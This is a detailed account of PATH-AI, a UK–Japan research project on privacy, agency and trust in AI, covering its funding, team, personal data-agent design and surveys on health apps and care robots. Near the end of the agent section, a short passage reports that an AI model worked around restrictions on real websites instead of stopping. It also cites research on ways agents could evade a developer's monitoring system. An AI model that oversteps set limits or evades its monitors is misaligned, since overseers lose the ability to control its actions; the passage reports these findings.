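# PATH-AI: the UK–Japan research project on privacy, agency and trust in AI (2020–2023)

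## The joint funding call, the award and the research team

PATH-AI was a research project on the ethics of artificial intelligence that ran in the United Kingdom and Japan from January 2020 to March 2023. Its full title was "Mapping an Intercultural Path to Privacy, Agency, and Trust in Human-AI Ecosystems". The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, led the British half with the University of Edinburgh. The Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP), the AI centre of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, led the Japanese half.

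Governments and professional bodies had published many guidelines for ethical AI since 2017, and these draw on much the same values. Hiroshi Nakagawa (中川), who led the Japanese team, compared nine of them in the closing report, *PATH－AI*, and found privacy in all nine and trust in the five latest. But people may use the same word to mean different things, and the project took up this problem. The UK team's interim report, *Privacy, agency and trust in human-AI ecosystems* (Wright, Leslie and colleagues, 2021), set out to examine how privacy, trust and agency (the capacity to act on one's own will and choose one's course of life) bear on AI in "very different cultural contexts", and what a focus on these values could add to international ethics, governance and regulation. If people in the two countries mean different things by privacy, an international rule on privacy may protect different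 things in each, or suit only the country whose idea of privacy the drafters had in mind.

### The call

The money came from three public funders. Two were councils of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The third was the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), acting through RISTEX, its institute for research on science and society. The three had never run a joint call before. The UK Science and Innovation Network's *SIN Japan assists first ESRC-JST Joint Call for £3m* traces the call to December 2017, when ESRC's acting chief executive, Tony McEnery, toured Japanese funders, ministries and universities and found AI among the shared priorities. A workshop in Tokyo followed in September 2018. The network, a government body that promotes British research links abroad, was also concerned that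 British and Japanese scholars in the social sciences, arts and humanities had written only 430 joint papers in five years, although those papers had far more impact than the world average.

The budget for the joint call grew twice. Before the call opened in May 2019, the funders expected to spend £2 million and ¥120 million on five to seven projects, according to ISBE's *Pre-call Announcement*, which gave researchers time to find partners. The Japanese share had risen to ¥180 million by the formal call, according to RESEARCHconnect's summary, *UKRI-JST Launch Joint Call on Artificial Intelligence and Society*. The British share, from UKRI's Fund for International Collaboration, had risen to £2.4 million by 22 January 2020, when the funders named the winners in an announcement carried by Wired-Gov as *UK-Japanese projects to explore effects of AI on society and economy* (2020).

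Applicants had to address at least one of three themes: impacts on humans and society, including happiness and wellbeing; economic implications, skills, work and education; and transparency, responsibility, governance and ethics. PATH-AI fell mainly under the third. The funders wanted researchers in the humanities and social sciences to take part in developing AI systems. They also encouraged applicants to compare the two countries directly and to work with policymakers, businesses and the public, as the grants site fundsforNGOs reported at the time.

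Thirty-one teams applied and six won funding, including PATH-AI. The other five projects studied public and professional engagement with AI in healthcare (Oxford and Osaka), AI in legal systems (Cambridge and Hitotsubashi), the automation of unpaid domestic work (Oxford and Ochanomizu), liability for harm in societies where people and AI systems act together (Cardiff and Kyoto), and emotion-sensing AI in cities (Bangor and Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific).

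### HITE and the idea of najimi

On the Japanese side, all six projects joined an existing RISTEX programme, the Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), which ran from 2016 to 2023. HITE aimed to identify the benefits and risks of information technology while engineers and lawmakers could still act on them. Its director, Jiro Kokuryo of Keio University, brought the word *najimi* (familiarity or natural fit) to the partnership. In the January 2020 announcement, Kokuryo hoped the word would help convey a Japanese inclination to think of technology and humans "in conviviality, rather than in hostility".

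The contrast is starker in a presentation from the same day, Kokuryo (國領, 2020), *人と情報技術の『なじんだ』社会の実現のための人文・社会科学*, on what the humanities and social sciences can do for a society at ease with its technology. In its slides, Westerners see robots as either tools under human control or killers, while Japanese people see them as friends. Westerners also tend to set artefacts against nature, while Japanese people tend to place both in one network. This is a familiar claim about Japan, but the slides offer little support for it. The only source cited is a 2004 article by Frédéric Kaplan, and the slide's heading ends in a question mark. Another slide charts the views of academics and business people from 72 interviews in 2015, whose expectations of a society full of AI range from optimism to pessimism and from small change to upheaval. Given that much disagreement among experts, a national outlook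 on technology was at best a hypothesis for PATH-AI to test.

Nakagawa's closing report defines najimi more precisely. A technology has najimi if it is ethical and useful, and if people feel no aversion to it and experience it as part of themselves. It must also fit the economy, the law and other institutions. Nakagawa hoped that trust would build on this.

The definition favours adoption. Nakagawa presents najimi as a condition for AI to spread through society and be used smoothly, whereas the UK team framed its work around ethics and regulation. Under najimi, a person who refuses a technology for good reasons counts as a case of poor fit, while anyone drafting international rules would treat that refusal as evidence about what the rules should allow.

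### The award

PATH-AI's British grant was ESRC award ES/T007354/1. It ran from January 2020 to the end of 2022, the full 36 months that the call permitted. The Japanese team originally planned to finish in December 2022 but continued until March 2023.

The published funding figures are pooled across projects, and neither the joint announcement nor JST's *PATH-AI*, the Japanese funder's project page, gives a sum for this project alone. A sixth of the pool would be only the average award per project. The call allowed each UK team to request between £360,000 and £500,000 and each Japanese team up to ¥30 million. The UK range referred to the full economic cost of the research, including overheads, of which UK research councils normally pay only about four fifths.

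The Japanese and British sides described the project differently from the start. JST's page focuses on the personal AI agent, software that manages a person's data for them and deals with service providers on terms the person has set. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2020) did not mention the agent in its April announcement. It said the project would lay the groundwork for an international dialogue on regulating AI, with multilingual research, a cultural exchange through art, and working groups in which stakeholders and researchers would develop policy recommendations together.

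### The team

David Leslie, an ethics fellow in the Turing's public policy programme, was the UK principal investigator. James Wright joined as a researcher in 2020 and worked with Leslie on the ethical background, the cultural history and the ethnographic fieldwork. Florian Ostmann, a policy fellow in the same programme, was responsible for political, legal and economic institutions. At Edinburgh, Charles Raab, a professor in the School of Social and Political Science, covered cultural and historical background, and Fumi Kitagawa, a lecturer in entrepreneurship and innovation at the business school, covered politics and the economy. Wright, *PATH-AI*, a set of slides about the project, lists one other member of the British team, Morgan Briggs of the Turing, who co-wrote the interim report.

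The Japanese side was larger, with 22 researchers and students in four groups. Nakagawa, a team leader at RIKEN AIP, ran the group on AI ethics, which had 15 members and took on the personal AI agent and the Japanese survey. Takehiro Ohya, a professor in Keio University's law faculty, studied how trust relates to law. Satoshi Narihara, an associate professor of law at Kyushu University, worked on the governance of AI and the data it uses.

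Osamu Sakura, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, led the group on culture. The group held a public symposium on 21 January 2020, the day before the funders announced the awards. The symposium's programme notes compare "culture" to a desert mirage that receded the more closely the group looked at it. The speakers, who included a Noh actor, an engineer of human augmentation and a developmental scientist, instead discussed the body as a more tangible place to look for cultural difference.

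Several of the Japanese researchers had already worked on government AI policy. Nakagawa and Ohya had helped to write the government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019), and both sat with Narihara on the communications ministry's council that drew up guidelines for the use of AI. These ties gave the project direct access to officials, but they also make its influence harder to isolate, since the researchers would probably have advised the government even without the grant.

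An advisory board reviewed the UK project. It met online in May 2021 and January 2022, holding two sittings each time to suit members' locations and schedules, and Nakagawa reported to it for the Japanese side. One member was Andrew McStay of Bangor University, who led the British half of the emotion-sensing project funded under the same call. McStay's *Advisory Board of PATH-AI* dates the role from 2022. He knew the subject and the difficulties of a UK–Japan comparison at first hand, but he was not an outsider to the funding scheme.

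### The work plan and the pandemic

The Japanese reports divide the work into twelve items. Four are background studies, covering AI ethics guidelines; policy, law and economics; cultural and social history; and existing governance frameworks. Two involve collecting evidence from people, one through interviews and surveys and the other through contact with stakeholders. One is the design of the personal AI agent, and another is a study of aesthetic sense and how AI might learn it. The remaining four concern an international framework for governing AI. The UK team was to work on it with stakeholders, both teams were to design it together, and a conference and publications were to follow.

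COVID-19 disrupted this plan within three months. According to Nakagawa's (中川) first-year report, *PATH－AI*, Sakura's group had planned to agree with the British team on which fields of culture to compare. It had shortlisted *Frankenstein*, *Metropolis*, *Her* and *Ex Machina* as works that might show differences between the countries in how robots and AI are portrayed and received. The discussion with the British team did not take place that year, and neither did a preliminary study of how the British fashion industry used AI. Ohya's and Narihara's groups postponed a joint seminar on trust and governance.

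Travel was impossible, so the teams met on Zoom. They held eleven joint meetings between April 2020 and January 2022, with about ten people at each, and the pandemic soon became the main topic. In May 2020 they compared how the two governments were behaving. On 18 June, the day before Japan released its app COCOA, they discussed contact tracing apps, which warn users who have been near an infected person. In August the British researchers reported on the social effects of pandemic measures.

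Contact tracing suited the project's question unusually well. Wright's slides highlight the privacy debates that shaped the apps, their dependence on public trust in government and large technology companies, and the gap between rhetoric and actual use. Both countries were also introducing the same kind of tool in the same months, which allowed a comparison the researchers could not have arranged. The 2021 fieldwork then widened to other health technologies. According to RIKEN AIP's *日英共同研究*, a Japanese note on the joint research, the teams chose contact tracing apps, diagnostic chatbots and conversational care robots. Wright drafted the questions, and Nakagawa and Wright then adapted them to each country's circumstances.

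The change made it harder for the project to produce the findings about AI in society at large that it had promised. People may accept or reject a tool in an emergency for reasons that have little to do with how they regard AI in a bank, a school or a court. The problem is clearest in the governance work. The section of Nakagawa's closing report on the joint design of an international framework mainly describes contact tracing apps in several countries and what went wrong with COCOA. Nakagawa concedes that the international framework was too large a subject to cover in full. The project did hold three online workshops under British leadership between July and September 2022, at which about thirty researchers and practitioners from several continents discussed the governance of medical chatbots, using UNESCO's ethics recommendation as their starting point.

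In JST's post-project evaluation, *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2023), the reviewers praised the team for revising its plan as events required and for keeping up regular meetings online. They thought that each of the twelve items had produced results, but that the items remained separate and the team could have done more to join them at the end.

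## Conceptual and design work on privacy, agency and trust

The British team compared how people in the two countries understand privacy, agency and trust, drawing mostly on earlier scholarship. In Wright and colleagues' summary, ideas about the three values in Britain usually start from an independent individual with rights and interests, while those in Japan tend to start from the relationships and settings in which a person lives. In this relational view, privacy, agency and trust arise between people and are not simply things an individual has.

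### Privacy and agency

Western writers on privacy usually begin by defining it either as a right to be let alone, as the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis did in 1890, or as control over one's own data, as Alan Westin did in 1967. Wright and colleagues trace both definitions to a liberal tradition in which people own themselves and may pursue their own interests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain took into its own law in 2018, belongs to the same tradition because it gives rights to individuals.

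The Japanese word for privacy, borrowed from English, dates only from 1964, though the idea is older. People in Japan have tended to treat privacy as something they adjust with particular people and organisations, depending on the setting and on how others behave. The British team borrows the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's idea that whether people have privacy matters less than whether their surroundings give them some.

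The difference affects who has to act to protect privacy. People with a right to control their data must read the notices, give or refuse consent, and complain when something goes wrong. The British team thinks this already asks too much of them, because there are so many cookie notices and terms of use that few people read them. If privacy comes from one's surroundings, more of the responsibility falls on hospitals, employers and app makers.

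Contact tracing apps showed another weakness of the individual view. Both governments first wanted a central database that officials could analyse. Google and Apple instead offered a framework that kept anonymised data on each phone and used Bluetooth signals, not GPS. This protected users but stopped health authorities from using the data for the public good, so two American companies had in effect set the terms for part of each country's public health system.

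The British team's evidence for a national difference is weaker on agency. Japanese has no exact equivalent of the word, so scholars either use *shutaisei* (roughly, being a subject who acts) or write the English word in Japanese script. Wright and colleagues accept that people can have an idea without a word for it, but still take the missing word as a sign that the group has mattered more than individual choice in Japan. That inference is weak, because few English speakers outside universities use "agency" in this sense either.

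The scholarship they cite is more helpful. Takeo Doi's influential and much criticised *The Anatomy of Dependence* (1973) treats *amae*, a kind of dependence on others, as the basis of Japanese social relations. Andrew Adams and colleagues (2009) described a self that shifts with the setting and with who counts as an insider. They also described Japanese society as a set of competing organisational "islands", with strong ties between ranks and weak ties across groups.

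The British team then applies the relational view to everyone. It argues that people form their identities through others, from an infant's bond with a caregiver to the respect adults give one another, so nobody chooses a course of life alone. If this is right, British people are relational too, and the two countries differ mainly in how they describe a person in law and public language.

### Trust and self-restraint

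Scholars disagree about whether Japan is a high-trust society. Francis Fukuyama argued in the 1990s that it is, and that trust between strangers helped explain its economic success. Wright and colleagues give the familiar example of customers in a crowded Tokyo bar leaving a wallet or phone on a table to keep their seats.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that one person trusts another only if the other is free to behave badly. Where the group watches its members closely and punishes misconduct, people can predict what others will do, but this gives them security rather than trust. Yamagishi therefore called Japan a low-trust culture and thought that trust needs more independent individuals.

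The phone on the table fits both accounts. The British team has no evidence of what the same customers do where nobody knows them and nobody is watching, which would help decide between them. But Yamagishi's distinction is more useful for AI. An employer who monitors staff with software may get reliable behaviour without trusting anyone. The British team fears that such systems will turn "trust, but verify" into "never trust, always verify".

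Wright's article *Overcoming political distrust* (2021) examined why many Japanese people followed their government's requests to limit their activities during the pandemic, despite having relatively little trust in it. As Wright and colleagues summarise the explanation, politicians linked *jishuku* (self-restraint) to a sense of what it means to be Japanese and tolerated public criticism of people and businesses that did not comply. On this account, the government obtained cooperation through identity and social pressure, much as Yamagishi's theory would predict, and did not need to win trust first.

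According to Nakagawa's report for fiscal 2020, Narihara's group found that both governments began with nudges, which steer people's choices without compelling them. The nudges had some effect, but both countries relied more on binding rules as the epidemic continued.

### How far the contrast holds

The British team warns against reading its comparison as a contrast between East and West. Cultures have no clear borders, people within each country differ, and both economies share the same flows of capital, technology and ideas. Some of the best-known relational accounts of privacy also come from Western scholars, including Helen Nissenbaum and project member Charles Raab.

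Japan has also changed its law, passing the Act on the Protection of Personal Information in 2003, and in January 2019 the EU recognised Japanese data protection as adequate under the GDPR. Wright and colleagues connect these changes with three decades of Japanese governments promoting individual choice. Japanese citizens now have individual data rights much like those of British citizens. The legal part of the contrast is therefore out of date, and the comparison is safer as an account of habits and expectations.

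Scholars disagree more sharply about robots. Hildebrandt and Danit Gal suggest that Buddhism, Shinto and Confucianism make Japanese people more willing to treat robots as friends or colleagues with a spirit of their own. Yulia Frumer and Fabio Gygi reject such explanations as a misreading of Japanese culture. The British team leaves the question open, but adds that politicians and the media may have done more than religion to shape Japanese attitudes to robots, by constantly presenting Japan as a nation of technology.

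Sakura's group used an online survey in March 2021, with 1,057 valid responses, to collect some evidence on whether a belief in spirits explains kindness to robots. In the survey, 12.1% of people felt life in stones, 53.2% did not, and the rest were undecided. 64.2% disagreed that it was fine to kick or hit a robot because robots feel no pain. According to Nakagawa's closing report, people who felt no life in stones were more likely to object to kicking a robot, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a belief in spirits explained kindness to robots. The group cautions that few respondents felt life in stones, which leaves room for error, and suggests that people may have different kinds of feelings about stones, animals and robots.

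The same group compared pictures of people with robots from web searches in Japanese and English. The Japanese searches more often showed a person and a robot looking together at something else, while the English searches more often showed them face to face. The psychiatrist Osamu Kitayama had noticed the same contrast between Japanese and Western pictures of mothers and children. The group infers that Japanese people may unconsciously see robots as something like small children. But the report gives no counts, and search results depend heavily on what advertisers and picture agencies upload. Neither study supports the claim that religion explains Japanese attitudes, and the survey is some evidence against it.

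### Nine guidelines for ethical AI

On the Japanese side, Nakagawa compared often-cited ethics guidelines, four from 2017 and five from 2019. They include the Asilomar Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published to address the dangers of very capable AI, and the OECD's recommendation. The table below shows how many of the documents stress each theme, according to Nakagawa's closing report.

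| Theme | 2017 (four documents) | 2019 (five documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 4 | 5 |
| Wellbeing | 4 | 5 |
| Human rights | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness | 3 | 5 |
| Control of advanced AI | 3, and 1 in part | 0 |
| Transparency | 2 | 5 |
| Accountability | 2 | 5 |
| Trust | 0 | 5 |
| AI agents | 1 | 1, and 1 in part |

Nakagawa attributes the change to a shift in the drafters' concerns. The drafters of early guidelines were responding to books by Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom about machines that surpass human intelligence. Researchers then came to see such machines as distant, and attention moved to the AI already on sale. That view has not held up well. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

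Nakagawa sees the newer themes as steps towards trust. A system needs to be transparent, which means that it explains its results and that someone can be held responsible for accidents. Accountability adds compensation, remedies and a duty to report harm. Few ordinary users can understand all this, so they rely on trust instead, and Nakagawa suspects that they judge the company's record more than the system's technical properties.

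Nakagawa thought privacy had lasted partly because it had become good business, since firms that protect it reassure customers and reduce their legal risk. This may explain why the word appears everywhere, but a tick in a table doesn't show that the drafters meant the same thing by it. The selection is also uneven for a UK–Japan project, because four of the nine documents are Japanese, some of them partly Nakagawa's own work, and none is specifically British.

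Governments also disagree about how to enforce the values they share. The EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law included fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The American guidance that Nakagawa examined left more to the market, while Japan preferred non-binding principles. A company could therefore face very different consequences for the same breach of privacy under each approach.

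### The personal AI agent

Only one of the nine guidelines describes an AI agent in concrete terms. This is the 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering association. Nakagawa had served on the committee for the relevant chapter and developed its idea for PATH-AI. The agent stores a person's data together with a second database of terms for their use. It works as follows:

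1. The person sets some initial terms, or starts from a template.
2. A provider proposes a service and states which data it wants and why.
3. The agent checks the proposal against the terms.
4. If they match, the agent releases the data. If they do not, it refuses, looks for a similar service or tries to negotiate a compromise.
5. If the terms do not cover the case, the agent asks the person and stores the answer for next time.

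Suppose a woman wants to buy a car on credit. The dealer asks for her address, her income and a year of location data from her phone. Her terms allow sellers to use her address for delivery, so the agent releases it. They allow lenders to see her income only for a credit check, so the agent offers it on that condition. They rule out sharing her location, so the agent refuses to share it. The dealer then offers a discount if it may keep her driving records for research. She has never faced this choice, so the agent asks her. She agrees to this for one year, and the agent adds her decision to her terms.

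The last step is important because nobody can list every possible use of their data in advance. But a new agent has little information and could make serious mistakes while it learns. Nakagawa proposes that the developer use other users' terms, with their consent. It would collect these terms under pseudonyms, find people whose buying habits are similar to the new user's, and show the new user what data those people had given for a similar purchase.

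This creates a privacy problem in a tool meant to protect privacy, because a record that links all of one person's purchases may identify that person even without a name. If the developer breaks the links, the agent can no longer find similar people. For Nakagawa, the choice depends on how well the developer governs itself, so users would have to trust the developer before the agent could help them much.

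### Before birth, in illness and after death

Personal data exist before a person can manage them and after the person loses that ability. Nakagawa's report for fiscal 2020 therefore extends the agent's role beyond healthy adult life. During pregnancy and early childhood, it would work like an electronic version of the handbook in which Japanese parents record a child's health. If an adult later developed dementia, the agent could apply the terms it had learned earlier. The design understates how much these cases differ, because someone else must choose for an unborn child, who, unlike an adult with dementia, has no past wishes to follow.

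After a person's death, the agent would handle their emails, social media accounts and financial records. It would have to find anything of financial value for the heirs and hide private information about other people who were still alive. Software at the time found names and similar items with roughly 70 to 90% accuracy. Even at 90%, it would miss about one name in ten, which adds up to many names over a lifetime of email.

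An ordinary agent's authority ends when the client dies, and software cannot hold a lawyer's qualifications. Nakagawa suggests two arrangements. The person could entrust the data to the AI agent and appoint a lawyer to supervise it, though it is uncertain whether Japanese law would accept software as a trustee. Alternatively, the lawyer could take the formal role and use the agent as a tool, which current law permits. Heirs might want to cancel the arrangement, but a Tokyo court ruled in 2009 that, except in special circumstances, they cannot cancel a contract the dead person meant to continue after death.

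Nakagawa's closing report also considers agents in the form of avatars that look and behave like their owners and could keep talking to visitors after the owners die. In a survey of 2,749 people in Japan, only 9.1% said they would let others view their avatar after they died, and only 3.7% would let it hold conversations. These figures rose to 12.2% and 5.4% if the operator would pay them during their lifetime.

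### Liability and trust in the agent

If the agent makes a bad contract, current law generally treats it as a tool and holds the people behind it responsible. Nakagawa would like to give some agents a limited legal personality, as companies have. The argument goes back to a 1992 article by the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum. Courts judge outward conduct, so they do not have to decide whether a machine has a mind. An agent with property or insurance could compensate those it harmed.

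Nakagawa concedes that victims may want punishment as well as money, and that liability might fall on the software alone and not on its owner or operator. The second problem is serious, and Wright and colleagues object to the idea of AI systems having agency for much the same reason. They argue that it hides the fact that people made these systems and may let those people escape responsibility. The two halves of the project disagreed on this point, and the British position is safer for anyone harmed by an agent.

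Nakagawa also says that Europeans resist legal personality for AI because of their monotheist background, while Japan's animist tradition makes it easier to see AI as a friend. But the scholars the report relies on to support legal personality are American and European. For contracts that an agent makes without its owner's knowledge, Nakagawa proposes the more modest remedy that they take effect only when the owner confirms them.

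Legal rules would not help much if someone else controlled the agent. Malware could take it over, or a criminal could pose as the owner. The agent might then recommend a dishonest seller, agree to an absurd price or alter incoming messages, and the owner would have no direct way to notice. Identity checks reduce the risk but cannot remove it. Nakagawa proposes that the developer run a second AI system to watch the agents for suspicious behaviour. The owner would then have to trust the developer, which would bear the heavy cost of monitoring every agent.

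Ohya's group asked how the law handles similar dependence between people. If clients can judge the work themselves, openness is enough. If the helper knows more than the client but the task is fairly standard, as with a doctor, the state can test and license the helper in advance. When someone manages an inheritance, the right decision depends on events nobody can foresee, so the law requires the manager to explain decisions afterwards and compensate for bad ones. The group concluded that controls on AI should likewise vary with the task and with how much the user understands. It added that rules can require a system to be trustworthy but cannot make people trust it.

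The project produced a structure for the agent, a plan for learning users' terms, legal analysis and the survey on avatars, but no working agent. Nakagawa credits two colleagues with simulations that informed the design, but the chapter on the agent gives no results from them and leaves implementation to future work. According to the chapter, an agent would also struggle to decide which facts about a changing world matter to its owner, an old unsolved problem in AI.

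The AI agents in use in 2026 are general-purpose systems that write software and operate websites, whereas Nakagawa's would mainly guard a person's data. Both are useful only if they keep to the limits people set. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Nakagawa's answer to hijacking was monitoring by the developer, which has also proved difficult. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the evaluation group METR described several ways an agent could evade the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents.

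## Interviews and surveys on health technologies in the two countries

Between April and August 2021 the teams went beyond earlier scholarship and asked people in both countries about three health technologies:

- contact tracing apps, namely NHS COVID-19 in England and Wales, Protect Scotland, and COCOA in Japan;
- symptom checkers, online tools that ask about symptoms and suggest what to do, such as the NHS's 111 website or the Japanese service Ubie;
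- care robots, meaning physical robots that hold simple conversations with older people, tell jokes and remind them to take medicine.

### Who took part

| Group | People | Method |
|---|---|---|
| British public | 26 | Interview |
| British experts | 17 | Interview |
| Japanese public | 501, of whom the British team analysed 26 | Web survey |
| Japanese experts | 23 | Longer written questionnaire, plus interviews with 3 of them |

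The British researchers found their 26 members of the public through Camden Council, a London local authority, and Carers UK, a charity for people who look after relatives or friends. The experts worked in public bodies, companies, universities and charities. In Japan the market research firm Intage ran the public survey. Most of the Japanese experts were researchers in medicine, AI or law.

The groups add up to 92 people if only the 26 Japanese responses that the British team analysed are included. Wright and colleagues give a total of 95, which is correct only if the three interviewed experts are counted twice. The abstract of the English edition also gives 95, without a breakdown. The error is harmless, but the British team left out 475 of the 501 Japanese responses and does not explain how it obtained these 26.

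Nakagawa analysed all 501 responses and published the main figures in November 2021 in *医療系 AI アプリに関する社会調査報告*. A longer version, *医療系 AI アプリに関する社会調査*, added the reasons respondents wrote down. Intage recruited the respondents from a panel of about five million people, kept those who said they had heard of the tools, and balanced the group by age, sex, occupation, region and income. Even so, 32 of the 501 said they had helped to develop an app, and 18 said they had helped to write ethical guidelines for AI, far more than we would expect among the general public.

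### Contact tracing apps

Both governments had abandoned their plans for a central database by the time of the fieldwork, but the plans had left people suspicious. One British interviewee still compared the NHS app to Big Brother. Many British interviewees had a very low opinion of the politicians in charge and thought they had ignored both the public and independent experts. But many were willing to install the app because they thought it would help others.

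Wright and colleagues noticed that people in the two countries explained this choice differently. Some Japanese respondents mentioned patriotic, civic or social duty and paid close attention to what people around them were doing. British interviewees spoke of social responsibility and doing the right thing. The difference is small, because both groups described an obligation to other people.

The full survey also gives a more mundane picture of duty in Japan. Of the 501 respondents, 245 had downloaded COCOA, and many said their employer or university had required it. Others had followed the government's recommendation or thought the app might be useful.

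When the survey asked what people would do if COCOA told them they had been near an infected person, 395 said they would take a test or isolate themselves, often to avoid causing trouble for their family and others. Of the 36 who did not trust the app's warnings at all, 19 said they would still comply. This fits Wright's earlier account of self-restraint, in which people cooperated without much trust. But British interviewees were also willing to use an app from a government they distrusted, so such cooperation is not unique to Japan.

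The role of privacy is harder to judge. When Nakagawa asked people to write down why they had not downloaded COCOA, most blamed its faults or doubted that it would help, and few mentioned privacy. But when another question listed distrust of the app's privacy protection as a reason for reluctance, 235 of the 501 agreed. The second question probably suggested this reason to some people. Yet only 35% of those who called privacy very important had downloaded the app, compared with 58% of everyone else. That gap is too large to be chance, though some people may have cited privacy to justify a decision they had made for other reasons.

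Respondents in both countries liked the idea of contact tracing but thought the apps had achieved little. Experts complained that neither government had held a proper public debate on how much effectiveness to give up for privacy, or had connected its app well to the rest of the public health system. Ten of the 23 Japanese experts had doubts about how COCOA was developed. They criticised the opaque choice of contractor, a schedule set for political reasons, and the dependence on Google and Apple.

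People differed more in the remedies they proposed than in their complaints. British interviewees wanted clearer information so they could feel they were making their own decisions. Japanese respondents more often wanted departments to work together and the government to learn to design better software, and some thought making the app compulsory would have worked better. Of the findings on the apps, this difference comes closest to the British team's contrast between individual choice and the needs of the group. It may also reflect what had gone wrong in each country, since COCOA's faults were well known.

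### Symptom checkers

Everyone the British team heard from in both countries had doubts about the accuracy of symptom checkers. A tool might miss a serious illness or frighten a healthy person into seeing a doctor. Respondents thought the tools were most useful for reassuring people with very mild symptoms, and most thought they were much worse than seeing a health professional.

Respondents to the full Japanese survey were less suspicious. When Nakagawa listed possible disadvantages, 327 of the 501 chose wrong information, about twice as many as chose either kind of data leak. But 350 said they would trust the advice they received, and 318 thought the tools could improve the medical system. Only 21 had ever used one, so most of these answers were not based on experience. Among the other 480, 263 wanted to try one, mostly to find out whether they needed to go to hospital. At least 19 people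 had confused the tool with an online appointment with a real doctor.

The clearest difference between the countries concerned their health systems. British interviewees, especially the experts, feared that technology companies would use symptom checkers to collect large amounts of health data and gain a way to privatise parts of the NHS. They also feared that the tools would restrict in-person access to doctors. Many interviewees already found it difficult to see a family doctor, and Wright and colleagues add that the NHS's own COVID-19 symptom checker had restricted access in this way.

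Japanese respondents shared the distrust of international technology companies that might make money from health data, but not the fear of privatisation. Private clinics and hospitals already provide care in Japan, while public health insurance pays for and regulates it.

Regulation also differed between the two countries. British experts described a permissive system in which companies released AI tools without clear clinical evidence and put the legal warnings in small print. Japan had no clear rules either, but the power of doctors limited what companies could offer. One Japanese expert pointed out that only doctors may legally diagnose, and that Japan has no nurse practitioners to share the work, so patients might as well go to a doctor first.

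### Care robots

Respondents in the two countries differed most on care robots. About 90% of the Japanese respondents in the British team's sample called them a good idea, and none expressed dislike. They hoped that robots would ease the shortage of care workers, give isolated people some daily conversation and help those who need care to keep their self-respect. Some welcomed robots as replacements for care workers. The respondents' worries were mainly practical. They feared that hackers might use a robot to manipulate or defraud its owner, and that the law did not make clear who would be liable for an injury.

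British interviewees disagreed about using robots to care for older people. One felt what the report calls an "ick factor", a physical revulsion at the thought of a humanlike robot caring for an older person. Others found the idea sad because it suggested that society did not value carers or old people. They worried that robots would make care less human, take money away from human carers or lead lonely people to become attached to a machine. Experts were more favourable but wanted better evidence of benefits and costs. Most interviewees said that robots "have a place", though few could say where that place was or what the robot would look like. All the interviewees agreed that robots should support human carers, not replace them.

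The full survey confirms that most Japanese respondents approved of the idea, but it also shows more hesitation:

| Answer | Public (501) | Experts (23) |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot is a good idea | 85.4% | 95.7% |
| Would like to use one in future | 61.7% | 95.7% |
| Uneasy about their use in society | 23.0% | 34.8% |
| It would be a problem if a user, such as a person with dementia, took the robot for a human | 48.3% | 47.8% |

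The figure of about 90% seems to combine the public with the experts, who made up almost half of the British team's Japanese sample. If so, about 85% of the 26 members of the public approved, the same share as in the full survey. But nearly a quarter of the survey's 501 respondents liked the idea in general without wanting a robot themselves. Respondents were also judging a description of a helpful machine, since only 189 had heard of conversational care robots, 11 knew someone who used one, and Nakagawa did not know of any major service that offered them.

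The British sample probably leans the other way, against care robots. People recruited through a carers' charity are likely to know the work well and have good reason to fear cuts in support for human carers. Wright and colleagues do not say how many of the 26 came through Carers UK, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to recruitment. They also do not say how many British participants held favourable or unfavourable views. The evidence supports a real difference in tone, but it doesn't show that most British people oppose care robots.

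### Privacy, agency and trust

People in the two countries had many of the same complaints about privacy, agency and trust. They thought companies and governments knew more and more about them, while they knew little about what the systems did with their data. Many felt powerless, and they wanted plainer explanations, better public education and a real say in regulation. Wright and colleagues call the way governments and companies make these decisions for people "technology paternalism".

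The answers on privacy do not fit the British team's suggestion that the relational view is more typical of Japan. Of the 501 Japanese respondents, 406 wanted to decide who could use their data from a symptom checker and for what purpose, and 408 thought people should be able to choose who stored the data. Most British interviewees also wanted to control their health data. One British expert compared health data to blood rather than oil, because they come from patients, who should have some control over their use.

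These figures give no sign that Japanese people care less about individual control, but they do not refute the relational view. It is easy to say yes to more control in a survey, and respondents were not asked whether they would read the notices and manage the settings. Some of the experts in both countries did support a more collective approach, warning that "privacy fundamentalism" could prevent valuable medical uses of data.

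British interviewees judged organisations by their motives and competence. Many trusted the NHS's intentions but not its technical ability, and their view of technology companies was the reverse. Several mentioned a recent plan to share family doctors' records for research, which failed after poor communication led people to suspect that the NHS would sell their data.

According to Wright and colleagues, Japanese respondents had fairly little trust in technology companies and even less in the government. The full survey asked more specifically whether people trusted each to protect personal data. About 70% trusted international companies such as Google and Amazon at least to some extent, and 65% trusted local and central government. Companies again ranked higher, but only slightly, and most people trusted both. Nakagawa found it ironic that people trusted the companies as much as the state,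 and suspected that they doubted officials' technical skill.

### Fear of weak and powerful technology

British interviewees worried that badly designed or badly introduced technology would harm people. Many of the Japanese respondents worried that technology would work too well, and feared losing control of it or living in a society run by automated decisions, which one of them called "extreme rationalism". They were also more optimistic about AI in general than the British interviewees, and more concerned that slow bureaucracy and cautious companies would leave Japan behind other countries.

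The full survey undermines this contrast, because Japanese respondents feared both AI's failings and its power. When Nakagawa asked all 501 people for their greatest concern about AI, some wrote that it was not yet good enough, while many others feared that it would surpass humans, take their jobs or rule over them. People in the same survey also complained about COCOA's faults and expected wrong information from symptom checkers. The report gives no counts for the written answers about AI, so we cannot say which fear was more common.

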